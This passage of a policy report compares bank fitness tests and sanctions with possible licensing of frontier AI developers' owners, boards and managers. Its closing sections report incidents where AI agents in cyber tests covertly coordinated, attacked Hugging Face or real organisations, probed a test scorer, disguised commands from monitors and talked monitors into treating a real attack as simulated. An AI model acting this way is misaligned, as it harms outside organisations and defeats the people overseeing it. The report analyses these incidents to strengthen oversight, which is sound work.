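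The case also made public a 2017 email in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him sole control of artificial general intelligence, and told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. So two of OpenAI's founders had raised questions about control and integrity six years before the board acted.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself. So no court decided whether Altman had been candid, whereas a tribunal had tested the evidence against Jes Staley of Barclays. Gadinis thought the trial focused on the wrong question, because it rested on the assumption that safety depends on having the right billionaire in charge. His criticism also applies to a fitness test that covers only individuals, because an honest chief executive can still make a bad decision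 that nobody else can stop.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, though it held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, so OpenAI negotiated with both. The California Attorney General's Office investigated for a year and a half and secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

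To complete a restructuring, OpenAI agreed to terms that resemble licence conditions, though no other developer has to meet them. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

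The two boards have mostly the same members, which is a weakness. According to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The other is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom OpenAI appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. If the committee blocked a release and the company's managers objected, nine of the 11 people who might have to settle the dispute would also be directors of the company. Kolter and Christiano could not vote on the company's board.

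The Foundation also has a financial interest. It has $167 billion, according to a December New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of that is presumably OpenAI stock, so a long product delay could shrink the charity's budget. The OCC worries about a similar conflict when a bank director depends on the bank's dividends to pay personal debts.

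The attorneys general have started to test the arrangement. Delaware served OpenAI with a subpoena a year after approving the restructuring, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California's lawsuit of November 2026 names the Foundation as well as the company. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information and redacted documents, according to *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the accusation, but a proven failure to answer an official's questions would count heavily against a bank's managers.

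Negotiated conditions can also change. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because it made a stock market listing difficult.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them answer to the public, so the company created a trust to choose some of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed its shares in November, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Their single special share lets them elect four of the seven directors.

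The seven co-founders control most other votes through a company that holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, including in elections for the remaining directors. The founders own only about 13% of the company, based on the shareholdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and the listing price. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of them can decide how to cast the special share's votes. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says that if they cannot form a majority, those votes generally follow the public shareholders' votes. The OCC uses a similar arrangement for investors like Adler, the hypothetical buyer who gave up control of some of her bank shares.

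NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, so they would have to work through the board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors freely and nominates a fourth, but appointing or removing the fourth requires the consent of a committee the founders are expected to control. If the three freely elected directors voted to dismiss Amodei and the three elected by shareholders voted against, the fourth trust director would cast the deciding vote.

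*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In October, loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was still unpublished and that one of the trust's board seats had been vacant since May. A regulator could demand the agreement and ask why the trustees had taken so long to fill the seat.

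According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how a regulated industry tests dangerous products, but neither man made his career in AI safety, so a bank regulator would probably ask for a specialist.

A bank supervisor would also object to Daniela Amodei's seat on Anthropic's nominating committee. She is the company's president, its board chair and the chief executive's sister, and she sits on the committee under a stock exchange exemption for controlled companies. The largest European and British banks may put only non-executive directors on their nominating committees. Anthropic could fix this in a week by replacing her on the committee, although the founders would lose some of their influence over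 the fourth trust director.

Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Each stake is at least 9% of Anthropic. But Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes, so a threshold based on votes might apply to neither company. Both also sell computing power to Anthropic, and a regulator would want to know whether either could cut off that supply to influence a decision.

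### Musk, Alphabet and Meta

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Before the purchase, filings with the Federal Communications Commission put Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at almost 80%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's structure with Zuckerberg's and Musk's. In practice nobody can dismiss Musk without his consent, so his fitness would matter more than the board's. He would have to disclose, for example, the securities fraud case that he settled in 2018 without admitting wrongdoing. He paid $20 million and gave up the chair of Tesla for three years. British officials would weigh how serious and how recent the case was, and might still approve him.

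Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Alphabet's directors have included Roger Ferguson, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve who knows financial risk well. But the board also oversees search, advertising and cloud computing. DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure for years, but Google ended the talks in 2021, so DeepMind has no separate board that could refuse a release Alphabet wanted.

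Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes and is both chair and chief executive. Large European banks must normally separate those jobs, while American banks often combine them. The Federal Trade Commission has already intervened to limit Zuckerberg's control over decisions on users' data. Its 2019 privacy settlement with Meta required a board committee of independent directors and made them hard to remove.

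| Developer | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Relevant expertise | Who would cross a bank's control threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | Managers, the company's board or the Foundation's safety committee | Kolter and Christiano, on the Foundation's board only | The Foundation; Microsoft, on its 2025 holding |
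| Anthropic | The board, on which the trust elects four of seven | Managers or the board | Dario Amodei on AI safety; Narasimhan on regulated products | The trust and the founders' company |
| xAI (SpaceX) | In practice, only Musk | Musk and his managers | Mainly investors and company executives | Musk |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Pichai for Hassabis; Alphabet's board for Pichai | Managers or Alphabet's board | Ferguson on financial risk | Page and Brin |
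| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg and his managers | Mainly technology and finance executives | Zuckerberg |

Sovereign funds do not appear in the last column. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, a Saudi state company, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before its merger with SpaceX, and that stake would have become well under 1% of SpaceX. None of these investors is publicly known to hold close to 10% of a developer's votes. A regulator could add together the holdings of funds controlled by the same government, as the OCC does with relatives' holdings, but the total would probably still be small. The regulator would learn more by asking whether a fund also finances a data centre the developer needs.

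Most of the powers to stop a release are also unproven. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each developer name the person who can stop a system and show that that person has used the power or tested it under independent observation. A regulator could run such a test as a drill, for example by asking OpenAI's safety committee to halt a mock release on a Friday evening and timing how long the engineers take to comply.

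### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The promised committees would make less difference at some companies than at others. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees, while at Meta and SpaceX the founder can replace any director who joins one. American law is stricter for large banks, whose risk committees must have an independent director as chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. Fan and Nguyen would similarly have corporate law require an AI safety committee. Gadinis wants a company's audit results to go to an independent, expert board committee, and courts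 to judge whether the company followed a proper process. Either proposal would give somebody outside the company grounds to complain if the committee did no real work.

### Whether independent boards make firms safer

Banking before 2008 offers little evidence that board independence is enough. Every director of Lehman Brothers except the chief executive was independent, but few had recent experience in finance, and the board's risk committee met only twice a year in 2006 and 2007.

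Lehman could have been unusual, but David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos (2012) studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. One reason was that independent boards raised more new capital, which hurt existing shareholders but protected creditors. A regulator cares more about the creditors, so the result may partly count in favour of independence. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a board that lowered the share price by delaying a profitable model to make it safer.

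Expert directors do not necessarily make a company safer. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and accepted them because shareholders stood to gain. An AI developer's board full of people who build models could make the same choice.

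The evidence for strong risk officers is better. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored American banks on measures such as the risk officer's seniority and pay, and how often the risk committee met. Banks that scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks did better if the risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. Cautious banks may have been more willing to appoint powerful risk officers, so neither study proves that the risk officers made the difference. Requiring a strong risk officer still seems a more useful licence condition than a quota of independent directors.

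### Whether founders and missions protect safety

Defenders of founder control reply that the danger comes from ordinary shareholders. Investors who want quick profits might vote to remove a chief executive who held back a model for six months, but at Anthropic or Meta they would lose the vote. On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Buyers also have little reason to complain, because the prospectus warned them that the company might give up opportunities for the sake of its mission.

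But a developer has to pay its bills whoever controls the votes. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could afford to delay releasing a model for now. A company with less cash might have to release a model to pay its suppliers.

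Founder control also lets founders pursue whatever they want. Zuckerberg's votes allowed Meta to lose tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while investors complained. He could use the same votes to defend safety research or abolish it. Anthropic's founders were running the company when it dropped its pledge to pause. Luc Laeven and Ross Levine (2009) found that banks took more risk where shareholders had more power, which is a reason to doubt that a dominant owner will be cautious.

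A mission-locked owner can have real power. In October 2025 the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk forced out the chair and six other directors after a dispute over the board, and the business carried on. Novo Nordisk still had its factories and patents, whereas OpenAI risked losing its researchers, who threatened to resign. A licensing authority could ask each developer who would run it if the chief executive left suddenly, and whether its suppliers could cancel their contracts. The authority would also have to examine Musk or Zuckerberg more closely than an ordinary chief executive, because no board or shareholder could correct the authority's mistake if it approved the wrong person.

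## What a regulator can do when a person or a firm fails the test

Bank regulators can respond in many ways short of closing a bank, and they use the mildest responses most often. It is unclear whether the fitness tests deter unsuitable people or are just easy to pass. An AI regulator could copy most of the bank regulators' responses, but would find the most severe much harder to use.

### From a withdrawn application to a revoked licence

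If British officials doubt a candidate, they ask for more information or call her to an interview, and the bank may withdraw the application. Both sides have reasons to prefer withdrawal to refusal. A regulator that wants to refuse must give written reasons, and the candidate can take the case to the Upper Tribunal. If the bank withdraws first, the regulator has no case to defend and the candidate has no refusal on her record.

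Officials can also approve someone for a limited time or on conditions, such as further training. Once a bank is operating, they can order it to correct a weakness and bar it from growing until it does.

Removing a manager takes more proof. An American bank regulator must show that the person broke the law, followed an unsafe practice or breached a duty to the bank. It must show that the bank or its depositors were harmed or that the person gained. It must also show that the person was dishonest or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. A manager who was honest but not very good at the job would probably keep it.

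Regulators also have powers over owners. In Britain, they can suspend the voting rights on an unsuitable owner's shares and ask a court to order their sale. In March 1991, four months before BCCI closed, the Federal Reserve ordered it to give up its hidden stake in First American.

A regulator's last resort is to revoke the licence, and it then needs a plan for the firm's customers. When regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, the FDIC moved the deposits to a temporary bank that it ran, and customers could use their money on Monday.

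### The cap on Wells Fargo

The best-known limit on growth followed a scandal at Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size of about $2 trillion in assets, according to *Wells Fargo Free To Grow After Fed Ends $2T Asset Cap* (Jarvis and Hill, 2025). The bank was also to replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year, according to a letter from the House Financial Services Committee Democrats.

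Under the cap, Wells Fargo could continue its existing business but had to shrink one part of it to expand another. To have the cap lifted, it had to improve its governance and risk management and have an outside firm review the work. The Federal Reserve relaxed the cap in April 2020 so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic, but did not let it keep the profits from those loans.

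The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after more than seven years (Federal Reserve, 2025). It kept the rest of the order in place until March 2026, when the bank had completed a second outside review. By then the work had "spanned nearly a decade" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited the bank's managers, its board and "strict supervision", according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). He was judging his own institution's policy, but the explanation is plausible because Wells Fargo lost a year of growth for each year it delayed, whereas Silicon Valley Bank could leave findings unresolved with little immediate consequence. Wells Fargo still got into trouble under the cap. The committee Democrats' letter also mentions a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission over its treatment of investment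 clients. There are few similar cases to compare the cap with, and Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called it an "unprecedented punishment".

The Federal Reserve could impose the cap on Wells Fargo without proving that any particular manager was dishonest. Action against individuals took longer. In January 2020 the OCC banned John Stumpf, the bank's former chief executive, from banking for life, and he agreed to pay $17.5 million. He had retired in October 2016, so the ban may have deterred others but came too late to protect Wells Fargo from him.

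### How often the tests stop anyone

The best British figures come from the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers. It approved 1,146, and firms withdrew 98. It had not formally rejected anyone since the regime began in 2016.

Withdrawals made up about 8% of the applications that ended that year. Some firms may have withdrawn because the candidate took another job, so officials probably discouraged fewer than 8%. The PRA interviewed only around 5% of candidates. If that share held for the year, it interviewed about 68 people, and at least 30 of the 98 withdrawn applications ended without an interview.

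Approvals have continued at a similar rate. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) reports that the PRA approved 1,130 applications in 2024–25 and the FCA approved 5,264.

Enforcement against people already in their posts is also uncommon. Between January 2016 and late 2020 the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and most of the completed cases concerned conduct under older rules. Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a commentary on the 2026 reforms, notes that nobody has yet faced a case under the statutory duty to take reasonable steps. Regulators have brought a few cases under the regime's separate conduct rules. In 2023, for example, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB Bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to oversee a supplier properly before a disastrous computer migration.

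American regulators seem equally reluctant to remove senior people at large banks. Da Lin and Lev Menand (2022) found that the Federal Reserve had never removed a senior executive from a major American bank, although several of those banks had admitted to breaking the law repeatedly.

### What a low refusal rate means

A regulator that refuses almost nobody may have deterred the unsuitable candidates, or it may be failing to recognise them. Suppose banks consider 1,000 people for senior posts and 50 are unfit. If the test deters well, banks drop 45 of the 50 before applying for approval, and officials catch four of the other five. If the test is weak, all 50 apply and officials still catch only four. The refusal rate is about 0.4% in both cases, but one unfit person gets a job in the first case and 46 do in the second.

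A regulator could check whether the test is weak or is deterring unfit people from applying by choosing 200 approved managers at random and investigating them much more thoroughly. It should find about nine unfit managers if the test is weak, and probably none if the test deters well. It could also publish the reasons for withdrawals, and check whether managers it had doubts about got into trouble more often than the rest.

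Banks seem to screen out some candidates themselves. They must ask for references covering a candidate's past six years, and the PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone whose references included an adverse comment. This suggests the regime acts as a deterrent, though it may also keep out people who made one honest mistake.

But other figures suggest that firms report too little. Over about four and a half years, they reported only 16 cases to the PRA in which they had disciplined senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, although there were about 7,850 senior posts. They reported another 104 cases among certified staff. Between 2014 and 2018, firms cut a responsible person's variable pay after nearly 400 serious incidents. The two counts cover different periods, and not every pay cut punishes a breach of the conduct rules, but the gap is wide enough for a regulator to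 look into.

These comparisons would work less well for AI, because five developers with 15 senior posts each would have only 75 managers in total.

### Whether personal accountability changed conduct

The PRA's evaluation was favourable. In its survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered under 10% of the firms the PRA regulates. That is a minor problem, because about 120 answers are enough for a rough estimate if the sample is balanced. The bigger problem is that regulated firms were answering their own regulator, which is why the PRA advised "a degree of caution".

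An independent survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, found a smaller improvement. The share who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The employees had less reason to please the PRA, but the survey had no comparison group outside the regime, and the range of staff it covered had widened. It also measured what employees thought of their leaders, so it cannot show whether misconduct fell.

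About 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. One reason may be that supervisors increasingly ask, in their letters to firms, which senior manager will fix each problem. An AI regulator could adopt this practice at once, even without the power to approve managers. If Larkfield's incident register has no entries after March, the regulator could ask the firm who will correct it, then follow up with that person in June.

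### The British retreat from prior approval

Britain is reducing the number of people its regulators approve. The government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms and made the first, modest changes in April 2026. On 22 October the FCA and the PRA proposed to abolish certification, which covers about 139,000 people, and to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator. The PRA would still approve chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs, but expects about 43% fewer applications for approval, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

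Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that the FCA expects this to fall by about 53%, or roughly £230 million. Firms would still have to vet the managers they notify to the regulator, and those managers would remain personally accountable.

Under the UK proposals, the posts that would no longer need approval include the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). People in these posts are supposed to stand up to the chief executive, who may prefer someone agreeable. The same article reports that the regulators accept that a lighter burden may bring more risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that unsuitable people could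 get through.

The change, which would take effect around the end of 2027, could at least provide evidence of whether prior approval works, which the refusal figures cannot. If managers in the notified posts got into trouble more often than before, while those in approved posts did not, prior approval was probably doing some good.

Britain's reasons for cutting back on approvals apply only weakly to AI. The FCA and the PRA approve more than 6,000 applications a year between them, many for posts at small firms. Approving 75 people at five very rich companies would cost little in comparison, so an AI regulator could keep approving heads of audit and risk.

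### Sanctions for an AI developer

Each of the banking sanctions has a possible version for AI, but a regulator would have to prepare for most of them in advance.

| Response | Version for an AI developer | What the regulator would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that lead to a withdrawal | The developer drops its candidate for head of safety | Enough expertise to ask good questions |
| Conditional approval | The chief executive may start once the risk officer can stop a training run | A way to test that power |
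| Limit on growth | No larger training runs, or no new customers | Access to records of computing power and sales |
| Removal of a manager | The developer replaces its chief executive by a set date | A deputy it has already approved |
| Suspended votes or a forced sale | An unsuitable owner loses control | A rule on who votes in the meantime |
| Revocation | The developer stops training and selling models | A custodian for the models and a plan for customers |

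Revocation would be very disruptive at the largest developers. Meta said in May 2025 that its AI assistant had a billion monthly users. The FDIC can move deposits to another bank because a dollar is worth the same there, but software that a hospital has built around one model may not work properly with another. The developer would still have the trained model, which somebody could steal or the owners could try to sell abroad. A custodian could keep the model secure and run it for existing customers while the developer trained nothing new, though nobody could recall a model that the public had already downloaded.

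Large developers would know all this, so a threat to revoke their licences might not worry them much. A regulator would need sanctions it could actually use.

A regulator could remove a founder, but the result would depend on the firm. Wells Fargo changed its chief executive twice between 2016 and 2019 and kept operating, while OpenAI nearly lost its staff within days of dismissing Altman. A removed founder with enough votes could also choose a loyal successor and keep directing the firm through that person. American orders removing bankers address this by also forbidding them to vote for the bank's directors. If a regulator did the same to Zuckerberg, the holders of the other 39% of Meta's votes would choose the board, so officials would have to examine them too.

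A limit on the size of training runs looks more practical. A regulator could forbid Larkfield from starting a run larger than its last one until it had filled its vacant posts and an outside firm had checked its incident register. Officials could check the size of a run from computing records, without first agreeing on what the next model could do.

But the limit would weaken over time. Suppose Larkfield's last run used 2 × 10^26 operations, and better methods each year double what a developer can achieve with the same computing power. After three years, a permitted run of that size would achieve as much as a run of 1.6 × 10^27 operations today. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit and estimate how fast methods were improving. A ban on new customers would stay effective for longer, but would not prevent theft or an accident inside the company.

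The Federal Reserve's timetable would also be far too slow for AI developers. Wells Fargo was still one of the largest American banks after seven years under its limit, but a developer that could not train a larger model for one year might lose its customers and researchers to competitors. A regulator could review the limit every three months and lift it as soon as the developer met the conditions.

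### Emergency orders and corrective orders

ARI's blueprint would let officials in an emergency halt a model's training, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall a model already in use. If officials asked a court to extend an order beyond the first 72 hours, the order would stay in force while the court decided, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence that severe harm was present or imminent.

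ARI expects officials to use this power rarely, because each developer's safety framework would already have to state when the developer must stop. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they settled the question. This would give the developer a strong reason to resolve the dispute quickly, but officials could use a weak objection to hold up a company they disliked. A deadline for resolving disputes would reduce that danger.

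Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act also allows emergency orders, but for lesser problems it relies on recommendations that a developer apparently does not have to follow. ARI's plan is stronger here because the government could penalise a developer whose framework fell below the federal standards.

Neither emergency power would help much against an unfit manager. If Larkfield's chief executive lied to an examiner about the incident register, officials would have a serious reason to distrust her but no evidence of imminent severe harm. A corrective order would suit this case better. The regulator could give Larkfield 30 days to reconstruct the register and have the risk officer report to the board, with a right of appeal. If Larkfield did not comply, the regulator could limit its training runs and then seek to remove the chief executive. Congress would have to write these steps into the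 law, because a regulator that could issue only recommendations and emergency orders would have to wait for imminent danger before it could require changes.

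## Whether governance can be judged without evaluation results

A regulator can learn a lot about how managers run a developer without seeing any test scores. It can find out who owns the firm, whether executives have lied to officials, and whether staff ran the safety tests they promised. But it usually cannot decide whether the firm's safeguards are good enough without knowing what the models can do.

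### Three kinds of evidence

Some evidence concerns only the firm: its owners, conflicts of interest, vacant posts, channels for dissent and candour with officials. Other evidence concerns how the firm handles evaluations, such as whether staff ran them on time, reported the results unaltered and passed them to the board, and whether managers then acted. The third kind is the evaluation results themselves. The table gives an example of each kind for Larkfield, the hypothetical developer.

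| Evidence | Example | What a regulator could conclude | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | The chief executive withheld reports of faulty devices in her last job | She may be unfit for the post | Whether Larkfield tests its models properly |
| Handling of evaluations | Staff skipped a cyberattack test that the safety framework requires | Larkfield broke its own framework | How dangerous the model is |
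| Results | The model breaks into a practice hospital network in 30% of runs | Larkfield should not release it without strong safeguards | Whether managers will keep the safeguards in place |

A regulator can reach most findings about the firm without knowing anything about its evaluations. The main exception is a finding that someone lied about a test, which officials could make only if they knew the result.

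Officials can also check some of the handling of test results without seeing the results. Dates show whether staff ran a test on time, and the board's papers show whether directors received a report. An examiner checking whether somebody altered a result has to read the scores, but can do so without trusting them. If the testers' log records a 30% success rate and the board paper gives 10%, somebody misled the board, which is serious even if the test was badly designed.

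To check whether managers acted on a result, an examiner also needs to know the developer's own threshold. If Larkfield's framework requires extra safeguards at a 20% success rate, an examiner who sees 30% in the log can check whether those safeguards are in place. But she cannot judge whether 20% was a sensible threshold without knowing what that success rate would mean for a real hospital.

Officials can get some hint of danger from facts about a firm without any test. ARI's blueprint would require developers to report every quarter what share of their computing power goes to AI systems doing research autonomously, and what share of that work people check. If the first figure rose from 10% to 40% while the second fell from 50% to 5%, officials would know that human oversight was weakening, but not whether the unchecked work was harmful.

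### Why test results can mislead

The argument for judging governance separately starts with the weaknesses of evaluations. For example, a model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and the company later recreated one of the incidents as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

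The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. If they would have stopped on a real system, the 30% figure overstates the danger. But Mythos 5 had also repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation during the real attack, so such statements offer little reassurance. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

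Results also depend on how testers set up the model. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during one cyber test could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. For example, a model that attacked in 10% of runs without these might do so in fewer than 0.1% with them. The lower figure is more relevant to customers, and the higher one to what could happen inside the company.

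The test may contain faulty questions as well. That cyber test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July 2026. If all 198 were impossible, a perfect model would score only 78%, and an official who did not know they were impossible might think the model could still improve a lot.

Tests can also become too easy, which researchers call saturation. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has since added harder ones. If one model solves 39 of 40 challenges and its successor solves all 40, their scores barely differ, although the successor may be much more dangerous. If a licence were tied to a fixed test, officials would soon learn very little from the results.

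Models may tamper with the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, OpenAI's agents disguised some of the commands they ran. METR saw this only on a small scale, and OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Anthropic found a different problem when it tried new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitors would have missed the attack because the model's reasoning persuaded them that its environment was simulated.

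Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to appear while a model is still in training, when they are hardest to measure. A regulator would therefore have its least reliable evaluation results when deciding whether training may continue. Despite these problems, an examiner could find out whether the risk officer's post was vacant.

### Why safeguards depend on what a model can do

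The argument against judging governance separately from evaluation results is that a safeguard that is adequate for one model may be reckless to rely on for another. Suppose Larkfield tests its models on a computer that can reach the internet only through one filter. The filter may be enough for a model that writes poor code, but not for one that can find unknown flaws in software. An examiner who knew only about the filter could not tell whether Larkfield had been careless.

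OpenAI faced this choice before the Hugging Face incident. Its technical report says the controls on its test environment balanced security and usefulness according to OpenAI's "understanding of the threat at the time". OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. An examiner could have seen gaps in the monitoring, but to argue that OpenAI had left the wrong work unmonitored, she would have needed her own estimate of what the models might do during that work.

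ARI wants both kinds of inquiry because evaluations can show that a model crossed a threshold without any response from the developer, while examinations can show that the developer never ran an evaluation. The second claim is plainly right, since a score on one test can't show that another test was never run. The first is only partly right. A score may show that a model crossed a threshold, but officials would have to check the developer's records to know that the developer did nothing.

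ARI would also have developers express their thresholds in terms of model behaviour or evaluation results, so even an examiner checking only compliance would have to read some scores. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that some rules may concern a model's properties, as long as they belong to a wider set of rules about the developer's activities.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

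The company had several warnings before the attack. The table lists the main ones from its two accounts, with records an examiner could have requested.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The team's notes and a list of who received them |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | The alert log and the rules for stopping a run |
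| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that the agents' shared software store was compromised at administrator level | The incident report |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | The name of whoever approved the restart, and what that person knew |

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance in early July, although responders had identified a message board on 27 June. An examiner could have discovered, without seeing any model's evaluation results, that such warnings were not reaching the right people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs.

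An examiner could also have asked which activities OpenAI's monitors covered. They read its models' written reasoning but did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI has since studied the incident and improved its monitoring.

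It is less clear that an examiner would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's own responders saw the alert in June and did not think it serious enough to halt the run. A permanent team of officials might have made the same mistake, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse did with the rust. The officials would have had a much better reason to intervene if they had known these models could find and exploit previously unknown flaws.

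OpenAI has since written a rule that officials could easily check. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If an alert arrived at 2 p.m. and the run was still going at 4 p.m., an examiner could tell from the times and the responders' notes alone whether they had followed the rule. She would need to know more about the model to judge whether 30 minutes was too long.

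### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's failure was simpler. It told its models that they had no internet access during certain cybersecurity tests, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and neither company knew. Anthropic discovered three incidents in July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed.

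Without a score or even much knowledge of AI, an examiner could have asked who was responsible for checking the connection and when they had last checked it. Anthropic says that careful checks of every path to the internet and live monitoring of the logs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

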